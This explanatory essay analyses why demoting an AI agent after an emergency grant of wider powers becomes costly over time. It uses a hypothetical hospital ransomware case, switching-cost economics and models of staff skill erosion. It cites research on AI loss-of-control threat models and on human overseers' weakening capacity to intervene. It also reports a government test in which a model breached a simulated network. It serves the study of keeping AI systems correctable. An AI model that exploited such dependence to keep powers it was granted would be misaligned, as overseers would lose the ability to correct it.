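# How Dependence on an AI Agent Given Emergency Powers Makes It Costly to Demote

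## What it means to elevate an AI agent in an emergency and demote it afterwards

An organisation elevates an AI agent when it gives the agent wider permissions or duties than its normal role carries, and demotes the agent when it returns it to that role. Emergencies are an obvious time to elevate an agent because there is suddenly more work than the usual staff can handle. The organisation normally intends this emergency grant of a wider role to be temporary. But by the time the emergency ends, staff, other software and outside firms may have arranged their own work around the elevated agent. Demoting it can then be expensive, even if nobody disputes the organisation's right to do so and every technical control works.

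### Permissions and duties

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works in a loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a fixed workflow or a single prompt. Besides the model, an agent has an input stream, tools, permissions, external data sources, memory and an output stream, according to *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices*. This is the law firm Reed Smith's summary of joint guidance that the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued in May 2026.

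An agent's permissions are the actions that an organisation's systems allow it to take, such as reading a log, restarting a server or deleting an account. Its duties are the work that people count on it to do. Permissions and duties usually grow together. When an emergency ends, an administrator can delete a permission in a minute, but somebody still has to take over the related duty or decide that it can lapse.

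Elevating or demoting an AI agent changes what it is authorised to do, not how capable it is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out five levels of "allowed autonomy", which grade what an organisation authorises an agent to do rather than what it could technically do. At level three, the agent executes multi-step tasks while people supervise it and can interrupt or reverse its actions. At level five, the organisation delegates operational authority to the agent, which acts alone within approved policies. Elevation moves an agent up a scale of this kind and demotion moves it down, so a demoted agent can still do the work it is no longer allowed to do.

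That can look wasteful, so it needs a justification. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that authority has to stay justified by current conditions, so it should be able to increase or decrease, and it can become inappropriate even when the agent hasn't changed. The end of an emergency is a clear example.

### Why an emergency widens the role

The usual reason for elevating an agent is speed, and the argument is currently strongest in network defence. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra try to break into a simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security controls than those in its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. The model succeeded in all 12 runs.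 *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, while the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median pace, an attack that started at 6 pm, when the day shift goes home, would be over before 9:30 the next morning.

In this test, nobody defended the network, the model's cyber safeguards were switched off, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. Evidence from real networks is less dramatic but consistent with the result. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, with more speed and persistence at lower cost. The agency added that none of the weaknesses under attack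 were new, so ordinary patching can address part of the problem without an elevated agent.

Officials have nonetheless concluded that defenders will need AI to keep up. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from the same five countries, said in June that adversaries already use AI to move faster and that "Defenders must do the same." The UK government is trying this on its own networks. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a joint centre of the NCSC and the science ministry that is exploring how to apply frontier models safely to cyber defence. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues more generally that just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, software developers now need AI to find and patch flaws as fast as other people's AI can discover them. The post calls this dependence extremely precarious, but it is discussing whole militaries and a single dominant AI company,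 a much larger scale than one firm's firewall.

Using AI in defence doesn't always require wide permissions. A model that rewrites firewall rules needs them, but one that summarises threat reports for an analyst does not. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders can't yet hand over work like rewriting firewall rules. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon's reason is that mistakes have different consequences in attack and defence. A failed attack simply fails, and a successful one gives a clear signal. A defensive action happens on the live system, often with no clear sign of success, and a bad patch or firewall rule can itself cause the outage it was meant to prevent. So a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon suggests judging any piece of automation by its reach,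 impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

This objection seems right on ordinary days but much weaker during an attack. A rule that wrongly cuts off a hospital pharmacy normally does real harm. When ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files so that the attackers can demand payment) is already spreading through the pharmacy's servers, the same mistake adds much less to the damage, and waiting for a person to approve each step adds much more. That is a decent argument for granting emergency powers, and also for ending them once the attackers are out, when wrongly cutting off the pharmacy again does more harm than waiting for approval.

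### A hospital group under attack

In a hypothetical example, a hospital group uses an AI agent to help defend its network. Normally, the agent reads logs and drafts tickets, which the network team acts on or ignores. One weekend, ransomware gets into the network. The chief information officer signs a 30-day emergency grant that lets the agent isolate machines, change firewall rules, reissue credentials (the passwords and digital keys that people and machines use to log in) and deal directly with suppliers about their connections to the hospitals.

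Suppose the hospital group's grant of authority follows *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deciding how much authority to give an agent. The framework recommends a written "operating envelope" that lists permitted and prohibited actions; the accounts, data, tools and outside parties within scope; the duration of the mandate; and the conditions for revocation. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026), whose worked example includes an agent that coordinates hospital discharges, also recommends specifying how control is returned. The group skips this item, which is easy to do during a ransomware attack. Everyone knows when the agent's powers end, but nobody has written down who does the work on day 31.

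By day 30 the attack is over, and many people and systems depend on the agent. The network team has stopped reading raw logs at night because the agent isolates suspect machines within seconds and leaves a summary for the morning. Ward staff who lose access to a system get new credentials from the agent, and the help desk staff who used to issue them now rebuild laptops. The agent wrote several hundred of the firewall's rules, and the reasons for them are in its own notes. The backup scheduler and the software that admits new devices to the network both query the agent before they open a connection. The firm that maintains the scanners has agreed access times with it, and a laboratory supplier expects it to confirm each reconnection. People made these arrangements because they were the quickest option during the crisis, not because they were careless.

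### Being able to stop and being able to afford to

The claim that the hospital group "can" take the role back might mean that somebody has the right to withdraw it, that the switch works, or that the group could cope with the result.

The right to withdraw depends on who holds authority over the agent. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), an owner who sets an agent's goals and keeps the authority to revoke or override them counts as its principal. If nobody keeps that authority, the agent counts as autonomous, regardless of how it got its goals. In the hospital case, the authority clearly lies with the chief information officer, who signed the grant and can cancel it.

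Raising an agent's privileges and lowering them again is a fairly well understood engineering problem. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital credential that ties together a human owner, one particular agent, a permission and a time interval. The delegation lapses automatically when the interval ends, and the owner can revoke it sooner if the agent misbehaves. Microsoft similarly advises its customers to keep an agent's baseline role small, raise its privileges only for the duration of a specific job, and have them drop back automatically. It also warns that temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice, and tells teams to rehearse disabling an agent the way they test any other feature. Microsoft presents these as familiar patterns and gives no figures, so how often temporary access outlasts its purpose is unknown.

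Suppose both of those go perfectly. At midnight on day 30 the credential expires, and the agent goes back to reading logs and drafting tickets. At one in the morning a nurse can't log in to the drug charts, and the person on the help desk has never reissued a credential under the new firewall rules. The draft tickets pile up in a queue that nobody watches at night. Revocation, the formal or technical act of withdrawing a permission, has succeeded completely. But whether the hospital group can bear the consequences depends on the cost of demotion, the one-off cost of moving work, systems and obligations off the elevated agent.

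Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw this distinction in a discussion of why an off switch may not be enough. An organisation, they point out, may keep its legal authority and its physical access to a system and still find it harder and harder to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. They write the practical capacity to intervene as a function of six things:

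$$C_{\text{int}} = f(L, O, A, I, D, B)$$

Here $L$ is the ability to locate the process that needs stopping, $O$ is how far people can observe its behaviour, $A$ is the availability of effective authority, $I$ is the ability to isolate or interrupt the components, $D$ is the dependence of important functions on the system, and $B$ is the availability of independent fallback capacity. The paper gives no form for $f$ and no units, so the formula is really a checklist, though a useful one. The right to withdraw the role falls under $A$, and a working switch falls mostly under $I$. The hospital group scores well on both. Its difficulty is with $D$ and $B$, which no change to the agent's credentials will improve.

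An organisation can therefore influence how disruptive demotion is. Sienicki and Sienicki name independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures as ways to make interruption less disruptive. In the hospital case, the fallback would be the people, procedures and simpler systems that can do the work without the elevated agent, and by day 30 it is much weaker than when the attack began.

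Research on much larger disasters uses the same idea to define loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts a definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which control is lost when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The paper lists overdependence as one accidental route, in which people rely on AI for so long that they lose the relevant skills or can't collectively decide to shut it off. This framework deals only with catastrophes, and the hospital's agent never leaves its owner's control. But in both cases, the cost of taking power back from an AI can help keep it in place, even when nothing prevents people from doing so.

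### Replacement and lock-in

If the hospital group stops trusting this agent on day 30 and installs a competitor's product with the same powers, it has replaced the agent but left the role unchanged. An agent still isolates wards' computers at night, the backup scheduler still queries it, and the help desk still has nobody who reissues credentials. Demotion means that people or simpler systems take over the emergency work, or that the work stops. Stopping it can be reasonable. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the five countries' joint guidance, suggests that organisations consider cutting low-value processes before they give repetitive tasks to an agent.

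The difference matters because replacing one agent with another can be much easier than doing without one. Planned Obsolescence describes ChatGPT and Claude, the model made by Anthropic, as "fairly interchangeable". Where that holds, an organisation that dislikes one supplier can move to another. It may still have very little freedom to do without an agent altogether, and may overlook this because it can switch suppliers.

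Dependence is also different from lock-in. Operational dependence means that work would stop or get worse if the agent's wider role ended. On day 10, with attackers still in the network, the hospital group depends on its agent, as it does on electricity, and there is nothing wrong with that. Lock-in is dependence that keeps an arrangement in place after the reasons for choosing it have gone. The group is locked in if the attackers are out by day 30 but it extends the grant because nobody else understands the firewall rules.

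An extension alone doesn't prove lock-in. After seeing a month of results, the group might decide that an agent with these powers is better than what it had before. One way to tell is to ask whether the group would grant the role today if the agent had never held it. If it would, it can make the role permanent through its ordinary approval process and consider Chismon's objection there. If it wouldn't, but the agent keeps the role anyway, the group is keeping it there because demotion is costly.

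### Where the evidence comes from

Few documented cases involve an AI agent that an organisation elevated for an emergency and then demoted. Agents able to hold such a role are recent, and an organisation that quietly extends a grant has no particular reason to publish it. Much of the evidence therefore comes from comparable cases involving people who worked alongside older kinds of automation, temporary permissions in ordinary computer systems, and organisations that tried to leave a supplier. The removal of Claude from US military systems in 2026 is a close, large-scale comparison, though Claude was removed rather than returned to a narrower role. Such cases can show that a mechanism exists and sometimes how strong it was in its original setting. We can only infer how strong it would be for an agent thirty days into an emergency grant, and the inference is weaker when dependence in the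 comparable case took years to develop.

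## How the cost of demotion can come to exceed its benefit

An organisation that demotes an elevated agent has to pay for the change, and the price usually rises the longer the agent has held the role. Demotion can therefore be well worth the money in the first month and a waste of it in the tenth, even if the agent behaves the same way throughout. A simple rule shows when this happens. The organisation should demote the agent when

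$$(h - b) \times T > K(t)$$

Here *h* is the harm the organisation expects each month from leaving the wide role in place, for example from a bad firewall rule that cuts off a ward's computers or an attacker who steals the agent's credentials. *b* is the monthly value of any use the role still has after the emergency. *T* is the planning horizon, the number of months ahead the organisation considers. *K*(*t*) is the cost of demotion after the agent has held the role for *t* months. The left side is the benefit of demotion over the horizon, and the right side is its cost.

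### A worked example

Take the hypothetical hospital group again, with invented figures. The wide role causes $50,000 of expected harm a month and, now that the attackers are out, brings $20,000 of benefit. The group plans 24 months ahead. Demotion would have cost $100,000 even on the day of the emergency grant, since somebody would have had to plan and test a handover. Each month in the role adds another $100,000, as the agent writes more firewall rules and the help desk gets further out of practice:

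$$K(t) = 100{,}000 + 100{,}000\,t$$

The role does $30,000 a month more harm than good, so demotion saves $720,000 over two years. That two-year saving is the same whenever the group demotes the agent, but the cost of demotion rises over time. When the grant runs out on day 30, demotion costs about $200,000, so the group comes out $520,000 ahead. At six months it costs about $700,000, and the group comes out only $20,000 ahead. The cost equals the saving at about month 6.2 and exceeds it by $80,000 by month 7.

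More generally, if $K_0$ is the fixed part of the cost and $k$ is its monthly growth, demotion pays until month

$$t^* = \frac{(h-b)\,T - K_0}{k}$$

The time the group has to act depends heavily on how fast the cost grows. If it grew by $50,000 a month, the group would have 12.4 months. That time starts when the powers are granted, not when the emergency ends. If the attack had lasted seven months, the group would have had good reason to keep the agent throughout, and then found demotion too expensive on the day the attackers left.

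The straight-line rise in cost is a guess. Real costs might level off once most of the work has moved to the agent, and if they level off below $720,000, demotion will save more than it costs however late it comes. The rule also assumes that the group looks 24 months ahead from the day it decides. If the group instead plans to rebuild the whole network and end the agent's role at month 24, each month of delay leaves less time for savings to add up, and demotion costs more than it saves after about month 4.8.

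### The effect of short review periods

A manager who looks only three months ahead sees a saving of $90,000. That is less than the $100,000 that demotion would have cost on the very first day, so this manager never demotes the agent. With the other figures unchanged, the horizon alone decides how long the group has:

| Planning horizon | Saving from demotion | Demotion pays until |
|---|---|---|
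| 3 months | $90,000 | never pays |
| 6 months | $180,000 | month 0.8 |
| 12 months | $360,000 | month 2.6 |
| 24 months | $720,000 | month 6.2 |
| 36 months | $1,080,000 | month 9.8 |

Renewing an emergency grant every 30 days can easily lead a group to compare costs over too short a period, even though frequent renewal looks like strict control. If the group asks each time only whether the next 30 days will be cheaper with the agent or without it, it will always keep the agent, because demotion saves $30,000 in that time and costs at least $200,000. After two years of such renewals, the group has borne $720,000 of net harm to avoid a $200,000 bill. The group can avoid this mistake and still review the role every month if it looks two years ahead each time.

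A three-month view also does less damage if the manager counts the growth in *K*. Demoting on day 30 costs $200,000. Waiting another three months before demoting costs $590,000, of which $90,000 is net harm and $500,000 is the demotion itself. The $300,000 increase in the demotion cost is like a debt that the group runs up over the quarter, but it is unlikely to appear in the quarter's accounts.

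### Switching costs and the loss of alternatives

Economists have mostly studied this kind of cost in markets, where it helps to explain why people stay with a bank they wouldn't choose today. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) writes that a switching cost arises whenever a buyer makes an investment specific to the current seller, such as learning to use a software package, and would have to repeat it for a new seller. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) add in *Coordination and Lock-In* that when these costs are large, a buyer's first purchase in effect commits them to a series, though the contract often covers only the present. Similarly, when the chief information officer signs a 30-day emergency grant, the hospital group also takes on whatever it will later cost to end the arrangement.

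The theory needs some adjustment for demotion because it deals with moves from one seller to another, which here would mean replacing the agent. In a demotion, the group's own network team and help desk take the place of the new seller. The investment to repeat is mostly knowledge, such as why each firewall rule exists and when each supplier connects. A competitor's agent might learn this from the first agent's notes within a day, while the network team might need months.

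Switching costs also affect prices. Sellers often charge new customers little and locked-in customers a lot. Klemperer explains that in the simplest models the early discount exactly offsets the later high price, but he thinks the outcome is usually worse for buyers. The discount is especially hard to get in an emergency, since few organisations invite bids while ransomware is spreading. At month 12, demotion would cost the hospital group $1.3 million and save it $720,000, so the agent's supplier could raise its fee by about $24,000 a month before demotion became the cheaper choice. If the agent is easy to replace, competition will keep the increase well below that.

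Many suppliers may compete for a contract at first, yet the buyer can have few real alternatives by the time it comes up for renewal. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, the economist Oliver Williamson (2009) attributes this mainly to "asset specificity", meaning that equipment, knowledge or skills would lose productive value if moved to another use or user. Once the buyer and the winning supplier have built up specific assets, other suppliers can no longer compete on equal terms. Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, call this change the "fundamental transformation". They note that it doesn't require deliberate investment, because two parties can pick up the relevant knowledge and skills just by working together.

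This describes the hospital group quite well. On the first day of the attack, it could have hired an outside incident-response firm, borrowed staff from another hospital or used a different agent. By day 30, any of these would first have to work out what the elevated agent had done. The group never decided to give up its alternatives, and no single firewall rule made them much harder to use.

The hospital group may be in a worse position than the customer in Williamson's theory, where dependence runs in both directions. A supplier that builds special machinery for one customer also loses if the relationship ends, which gives the customer bargaining power. The agent's supplier, however, may have invested very little in this hospital group. Tadelis and Williamson also point out that specific assets are hazardous only when the contract has gaps, since a contract could in principle settle in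 advance what happens when circumstances change. The hospital group's grant has a large gap, because it doesn't specify who does the work on day 31.

### Why the role outlasts the emergency

Switching costs explain why leaving is expensive. They also allow a brief event to have a lasting effect, as Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, showed for firms entering and leaving a market. In his model, the price of a firm's product moves unpredictably, and the firm pays a one-off cost to enter the market and another to leave it. The best policy is to enter above one trigger price and leave below another. If *w* is the running cost per unit of output, *r* the interest rate, and *E* and *X* the costs of entry and exit per unit, the triggers satisfy

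$$P_{\text{enter}} > w + rE \qquad\qquad P_{\text{leave}} < w - rX$$

Suppose the running cost is $100 and the interest on each one-off cost is $10. The firm enters only at some price above $110 and leaves only at some price below $90. If a boom raises the price enough for the firm to enter, and the price then falls back to $100, the firm stays, although it would never have entered at that price. Economists call this hysteresis, an effect that persists after its cause has gone. The gap between the entry and exit prices is wider than the interest alone would make it, because a firm that is losing money has a reason to wait in case prices recover. Dixit found that the effect was significant even when the one-off costs were small, and *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* (1989) found that the range of prices over which a firm neither enters nor leaves tends to widen as those costs rise.

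For the hospital group, the ransomware attack corresponds to the boom. It makes the wide role worth granting, and after it ends, the cost of demotion keeps the role in place. With a 24-month horizon, the group will demote on day 30 only if the role does at least $8,300 a month in net harm. That threshold rises to about $29,200 at month 6 and about $54,200 at month 12. A year after the grant, the group would therefore keep a role that does $50,000 a month in net harm, though it would never grant such a role in the first place. Dixit treats entry and exit costs as fixed while prices vary, but the group's exit cost grows, so the range of harmful roles it will tolerate widens every month.

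Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, found a similar effect in a mathematical model of people choosing whether to work with AI. A temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, could leave people relying on AI after the advantage ended because their own skills had eroded. Lambiotte didn't calibrate the model against data, so the model supports the mechanism but not any particular number of months.

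### Switching costs and the sunk-cost error

*K* contains only future spending that the group avoids by keeping the agent. Counting it is therefore not the sunk-cost error, which is letting money that can't be recovered influence a decision about the future. An organisation that keeps an agent because of "what it has put into it" will sometimes be making that error.

Suppose the hospital group spent $400,000 in the first weeks on connecting the agent to its systems. At month 3, demotion would cost another $400,000 and save $720,000, so the group should demote the agent and gain $320,000. A finance director who objects that demotion would also "throw away" the $400,000 already spent is counting the cost as $800,000, and wrongly concludes that the agent should stay. That money is gone whether or not the agent is demoted. The earlier spending would matter only if the group expected to need the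 wide role again and would have to pay for the connections a second time. This is why Dixit's entry cost, though already sunk, still affects a firm's decision to leave. Keeping the connections in working order would remove most of this reason to delay demotion.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss all of *K* as sunk. The help desk still needs training and somebody still has to work out several hundred firewall rules, even though a new chief information officer might say that the dependence was the last one's fault and shouldn't influence anyone now. A useful check for any cost is whether the group will incur it only if it demotes the agent. Retraining therefore counts, but a licence fee that the group has already paid and can't get back doesn't.

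### Is it right to keep the agent if that is cheaper?

By month 7, keeping the agent costs the hospital group $80,000 less than demoting it. This seems to be a reason to keep it and to treat lock-in as only a complaint about the past. Williamson makes a careful version of this argument. Under his "remediableness" criterion, an existing arrangement is presumed efficient unless somebody can describe a feasible alternative and implement it at an expected net gain, after counting the cost of the change. Demotion would win if the group were choosing from scratch, but that isn't enough if switching costs more than it is worth. Williamson meant the criterion as a check on policy analysts who compare real institutions with ideal ones.

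The criterion is sound but too narrow to support the objection. The group can use it to decide what to do at month 7, but it doesn't justify having waited until then. On day 30 demotion was feasible, with an expected net gain of $520,000, so by the same criterion the group should have demoted the agent then. Williamson also allows people to rebut the presumption by showing that the obstacles to change are unfair, and he gives predatory behaviour as an example. Klemperer describes how Gillette repeatedly changed the design of its razors so that competitors' blades wouldn't fit. If an agent's supplier similarly made the agent's notes hard to export, the resulting increase in *K* would be a poor argument for keeping the agent.

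The calculation may also leave out harm to other people. The hospital group will notice its own overtime bill, but perhaps not the patient who waits an extra week for a scan or the laboratory whose delivery goes to waste. If those losses total $15,000 a month, the full saving from demotion is $1.08 million and demotion is worthwhile until month 9.8. *K* can be misleading too, because a cancellation fee is a cost to the group but income to the supplier, so society as a whole loses nothing.

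Some of this harm appears only when many organisations make the same choice. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) uses game theory to argue that delegating to AI can suit each user yet create a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Hila is concerned with individual users and the decline of shared standards of knowledge, but hospitals might face something similar with skilled staff. If every hospital in a region has agents manage its firewalls, there will be fewer skilled people to hire when one hospital wants to stop, and no hospital has a reason to consider how its own choice makes hiring harder for the others.

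Risks that show up late are harder to deal with, because the group can't count a harm it hasn't seen. Suppose that $20,000 of the $50,000 in monthly harm is visible, as small outages, and that the other $30,000 comes from a one-in-fifty chance each month that an attacker takes over the agent and causes $1.5 million of damage. There is about an 89% chance of no attack in the first six months. A group that judges by experience will most likely put *h* at $20,000, which equals the benefit, and see no reason to demote. By the time an attack comes, demotion may already cost more than it would save.

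### The value of keeping the choice open

Uncertainty about harm can justify early demotion even when the basic rule favours keeping the agent. The idea comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered irreversible development, such as building on wilderness, when the value of preservation is uncertain. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such development to some extent. The OECD defines the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

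Suppose that on day 30 the hospital group thinks the role's expected harm is either $5,000 or $50,000 a month, with equal odds. By month 7, an audit of the agent's first month will show which is true. The benefit is still $20,000 a month, and the group could restore the role after a demotion for $20,000. The average harm is $27,500, so demotion saves an average of $7,500 a month, or $180,000 over two years, at a cost of $200,000. The basic rule therefore favours keeping the agent. Comparing all the plans gives a different answer:

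| Plan on day 30 | Result if harm is low | Result if harm is high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demote for good | −$200,000 | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| Keep the role | +$360,000 | −$720,000 | −$180,000 |
| Demote now, restore the role at month 7 if the audit finds low harm | +$50,000 | −$200,000 | −$75,000 |

Demoting the agent now and waiting for the audit is the best plan by $105,000. Keeping the agent in its role while waiting for the same audit doesn't help, because if the findings are bad, demotion will by then cost $800,000 and prevent only $540,000 of further harm. In this example, demotion is the step the group can cheaply reverse, though managers may see it as drastic and an extension as cautious.

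This depends on *K* growing. If demotion still cost only $200,000 at month 7, the best plan would be to keep the agent in the role, wait for the audit and demote it only if the news was bad, for an average loss of $10,000. That is closer to Dixit's model, in which the cost of leaving stays the same and waiting is often sensible. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how option value in this kind of investment theory relates to option value in Arrow and Fisher's work. For an elevated agent, the practical question is whether the organisation can wait without making demotion more expensive. Slowing the growth of *K* lets the organisation learn more before it decides.

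The objection still holds if the hospital group reaches month 7 having counted the harm to patients and suppliers, looked for rare risks and planned far enough ahead, and expects to learn nothing that would change its mind. Demoting the agent entirely would then waste $80,000. The group should still check whether withdrawing one power would save more than it costs. Suppose that dealing with suppliers accounts for $10,000 of the monthly net harm and $100,000 of the demotion cost. Taking back that duty alone would cost $100,000 and save $240,000 over two years. If no duty is worth taking back, the group should keep the role, even though it would have done better to end it on day 30.

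## How staff lose the skills and capacity to take the work back

In the hospital example, demoting the agent gets harder each month, partly because help desk staff forget how to do the work, some of them move to other jobs, and those who remain no longer know what state the network is in. Each of these losses needs a different remedy. Staff who take a refresher course on firewalls, for example, still won't know why the agent cut off a particular server.

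### What happens to people who only watch

Research on this problem began in factories and aircraft, long before AI agents. Engineers had automated the normal running of industrial plants and left a human operator to monitor the controls and take over if something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that this arrangement deprives operators of the practice they need to take over. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth moves, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. These skills decline without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than running it under normal conditions.

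Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and that they learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. People don't retain classroom teaching without practical exercises. A written guide to reissuing credentials would therefore be of limited use to the hospital's night staff without practice.

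Even a skilled person needs to know the current state of the system before taking over. Bainbridge wrote that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. This gave them a set of predictions and half-made decisions, which is more useful than a list of readings. Somebody who has to take over suddenly has none of this. An outside network engineer with 20 years' experience would be in much the same position at one in the morning on day 31, because the reasons for several hundred firewall rules are in the agent's notes. Staff lose this knowledge faster than they lose skill, probably within days of handing over the work, but in a small system they can also regain it quickly.

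The hospital group's network team may struggle even to check the agent's work. Bainbridge doubted that people can do this kind of monitoring for long. Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Keeping a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer also weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

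*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. Users are often trying to finish their own work while approving an agent's steps, and people who face repeated approval requests stop reading them closely. The paper cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. It is a position paper, and much of the research behind it concerns chatbots and older automation. Still, it describes the hospital's network team fairly well, since the team now relies on the agent's own morning summary.

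Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, and Bainbridge warned that the problem may be beyond control by the time it becomes visible. Suppose a broken link between two hospital databases keeps locking nurses out, and the agent reissues their credentials within seconds each time. Ward staff notice nothing until the agent goes back to only drafting tickets. The lockouts then look like harm caused by the demotion, although the fault is months old and needed repair anyway.

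### Staff who have moved to other work

Help desk staff may remember how to issue credentials but no longer have the time. Suppose four people once spent half their time on this work, the equivalent of two full-time jobs, and now spend that time rebuilding laptops. If the agent's role ends, either the credentials or the laptops have to wait. If two of the four have left, and the group didn't replace them because the desk was coping, retraining the other two won't make up for the lost hours. The group has to recruit, which may take longer than the emergency did.

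Evidence about staffing is thinner than evidence about skill. Bainbridge observed that the people monitoring the automated plants of her day were former manual operators, and that the plants relied on skills later generations of operators couldn't be expected to have. If a fifth of a team left each year and every newcomer worked only alongside the agent, 36% of the team would never have done the job by hand after two years, and about half after three. This matters little during a 30-day grant but a great deal if the organisation keeps renewing it, because newcomers have no old skill to refresh.

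### Lambiotte's model of skill loss in a group

So far this concerns single workers and teams that lose people. Colleagues also influence each other, and this is how skill loss spreads in Lambiotte's model. Each person in the model works either with AI or without it, and gets a payoff that stands for the value of their work:

$$\pi_{\text{without AI}} = s \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{with AI}} = b - cx$$

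Here *s* is the person's own skill, from 0 to 1, and *b* is the benefit of AI. The term *cx* lowers the value of AI-assisted work as the share of people using AI, *x*, grows, because their output becomes more similar. Lambiotte sets *c* to zero for the main results, so AI-assisted work is worth the same amount, *b*, to experts and novices.

Skill grows with practice and erodes with reliance on AI:

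$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \lambda_H(1-s)\ \text{ without AI} \qquad\qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = -\lambda_A s\ \text{ with AI}$$

Lambiotte usually sets the rates of skill loss and skill gain at 0.2 per unit of time. The unit is the average time between occasions when a person reconsiders whether to use AI, and Lambiotte suggests a week as an illustration. If the unit is a week, an expert who stops practising loses half their skill in about three and a half weeks, and a person with no skill gets halfway to full skill in the same time.

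When people reconsider, they look at a randomly chosen colleague. If that colleague works the other way, they copy them with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,(\pi_{\text{colleague}} - \pi_{\text{own}})$$

With Lambiotte's value of 0.8 for *β*, a person has a 50% chance of copying an equally successful colleague and a 70% chance of copying one whose payoff is 0.5 higher. People compare current results without working out what they themselves would earn after switching. An AI user who copies a skilled colleague therefore starts working unaided with whatever skill they have left.

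This produces two thresholds. If one member of a group of experts, all with a skill of 1, starts using AI, the others tend to follow only if AI-assisted work is worth more than expert work, so AI spreads when *b* is above 1. Now suppose everybody in a group has used AI for so long that their skill is zero, and one person, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, tries working without it. The holdout has no skill in the first week and improves in the second, but typically gives up after about two weeks because everyone nearby uses AI. Their skill over that time averages only about 0.3. Enough colleagues follow only if this average is higher than *b*, so the group returns to unaided work only when *b* falls below about 0.32. When *b* is between 0.32 and 1, a group of experts stays expert and a group of AI users stays dependent. If skills never eroded, the holdout would start as an expert and both thresholds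 would be 1.

When payoffs have only a weak influence on whom people copy, the return threshold has a simple form:

$$\theta^* = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{2\lambda_H}{\lambda_R}$$

Here *λ*<sub>R</sub> is how often people reconsider. The usual settings give *ρ* = 0.4 and a threshold of 0.29, slightly below the 0.32 that Lambiotte gets with *β* at 0.8. The speed of erosion doesn't appear in the formula, because a holdout who starts from zero has the same amount to relearn however quickly the skill was lost. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so better retraining would let a group return to unaided work even when AI is more useful.

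### How long a temporary advantage has to last

An emergency resembles a period in which AI is unusually valuable, and Lambiotte simulated such a period. In this experiment, 10,000 simulated people chose at random 2% of the time, so that there was always somebody to copy. At first, most of them worked without AI and *b* was 0.6. Lambiotte then raised *b* to 1.2, held it there for a set time, returned it to 0.6 and ran the simulation for another 400 units of time.

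When the boost lasted 15 units, none of the 20 runs stayed at high AI use afterward. At 16 units 30% did, and at 17 or more all did. If a unit is a week, the critical duration is about four months, or roughly three times the five weeks that skills take to adapt. The change is this abrupt partly because the population is large and uniform. A real team of a dozen people would be much less predictable.

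Faster erosion shortens the time needed. The table converts Lambiotte's erosion rates into the time in which an unused skill halves, again taking a unit as a week:

| Time for an unused skill to halve | Boost needed for lasting dependence |
|---|---|
| 13.9 weeks | about 37 weeks |
| 6.9 weeks | 21 weeks |
| 3.5 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 1.7 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 0.9 weeks | 11 weeks |

These results roughly fit a fixed nine weeks plus a period that is longer when erosion is slower. The fixed nine weeks could be the time AI use takes to spread from a small minority, although Lambiotte notes that the fit can't separate the two causes. When people chose at random only 0.5% of the time, there were fewer early users to copy, and the critical duration rose to about 24 weeks.

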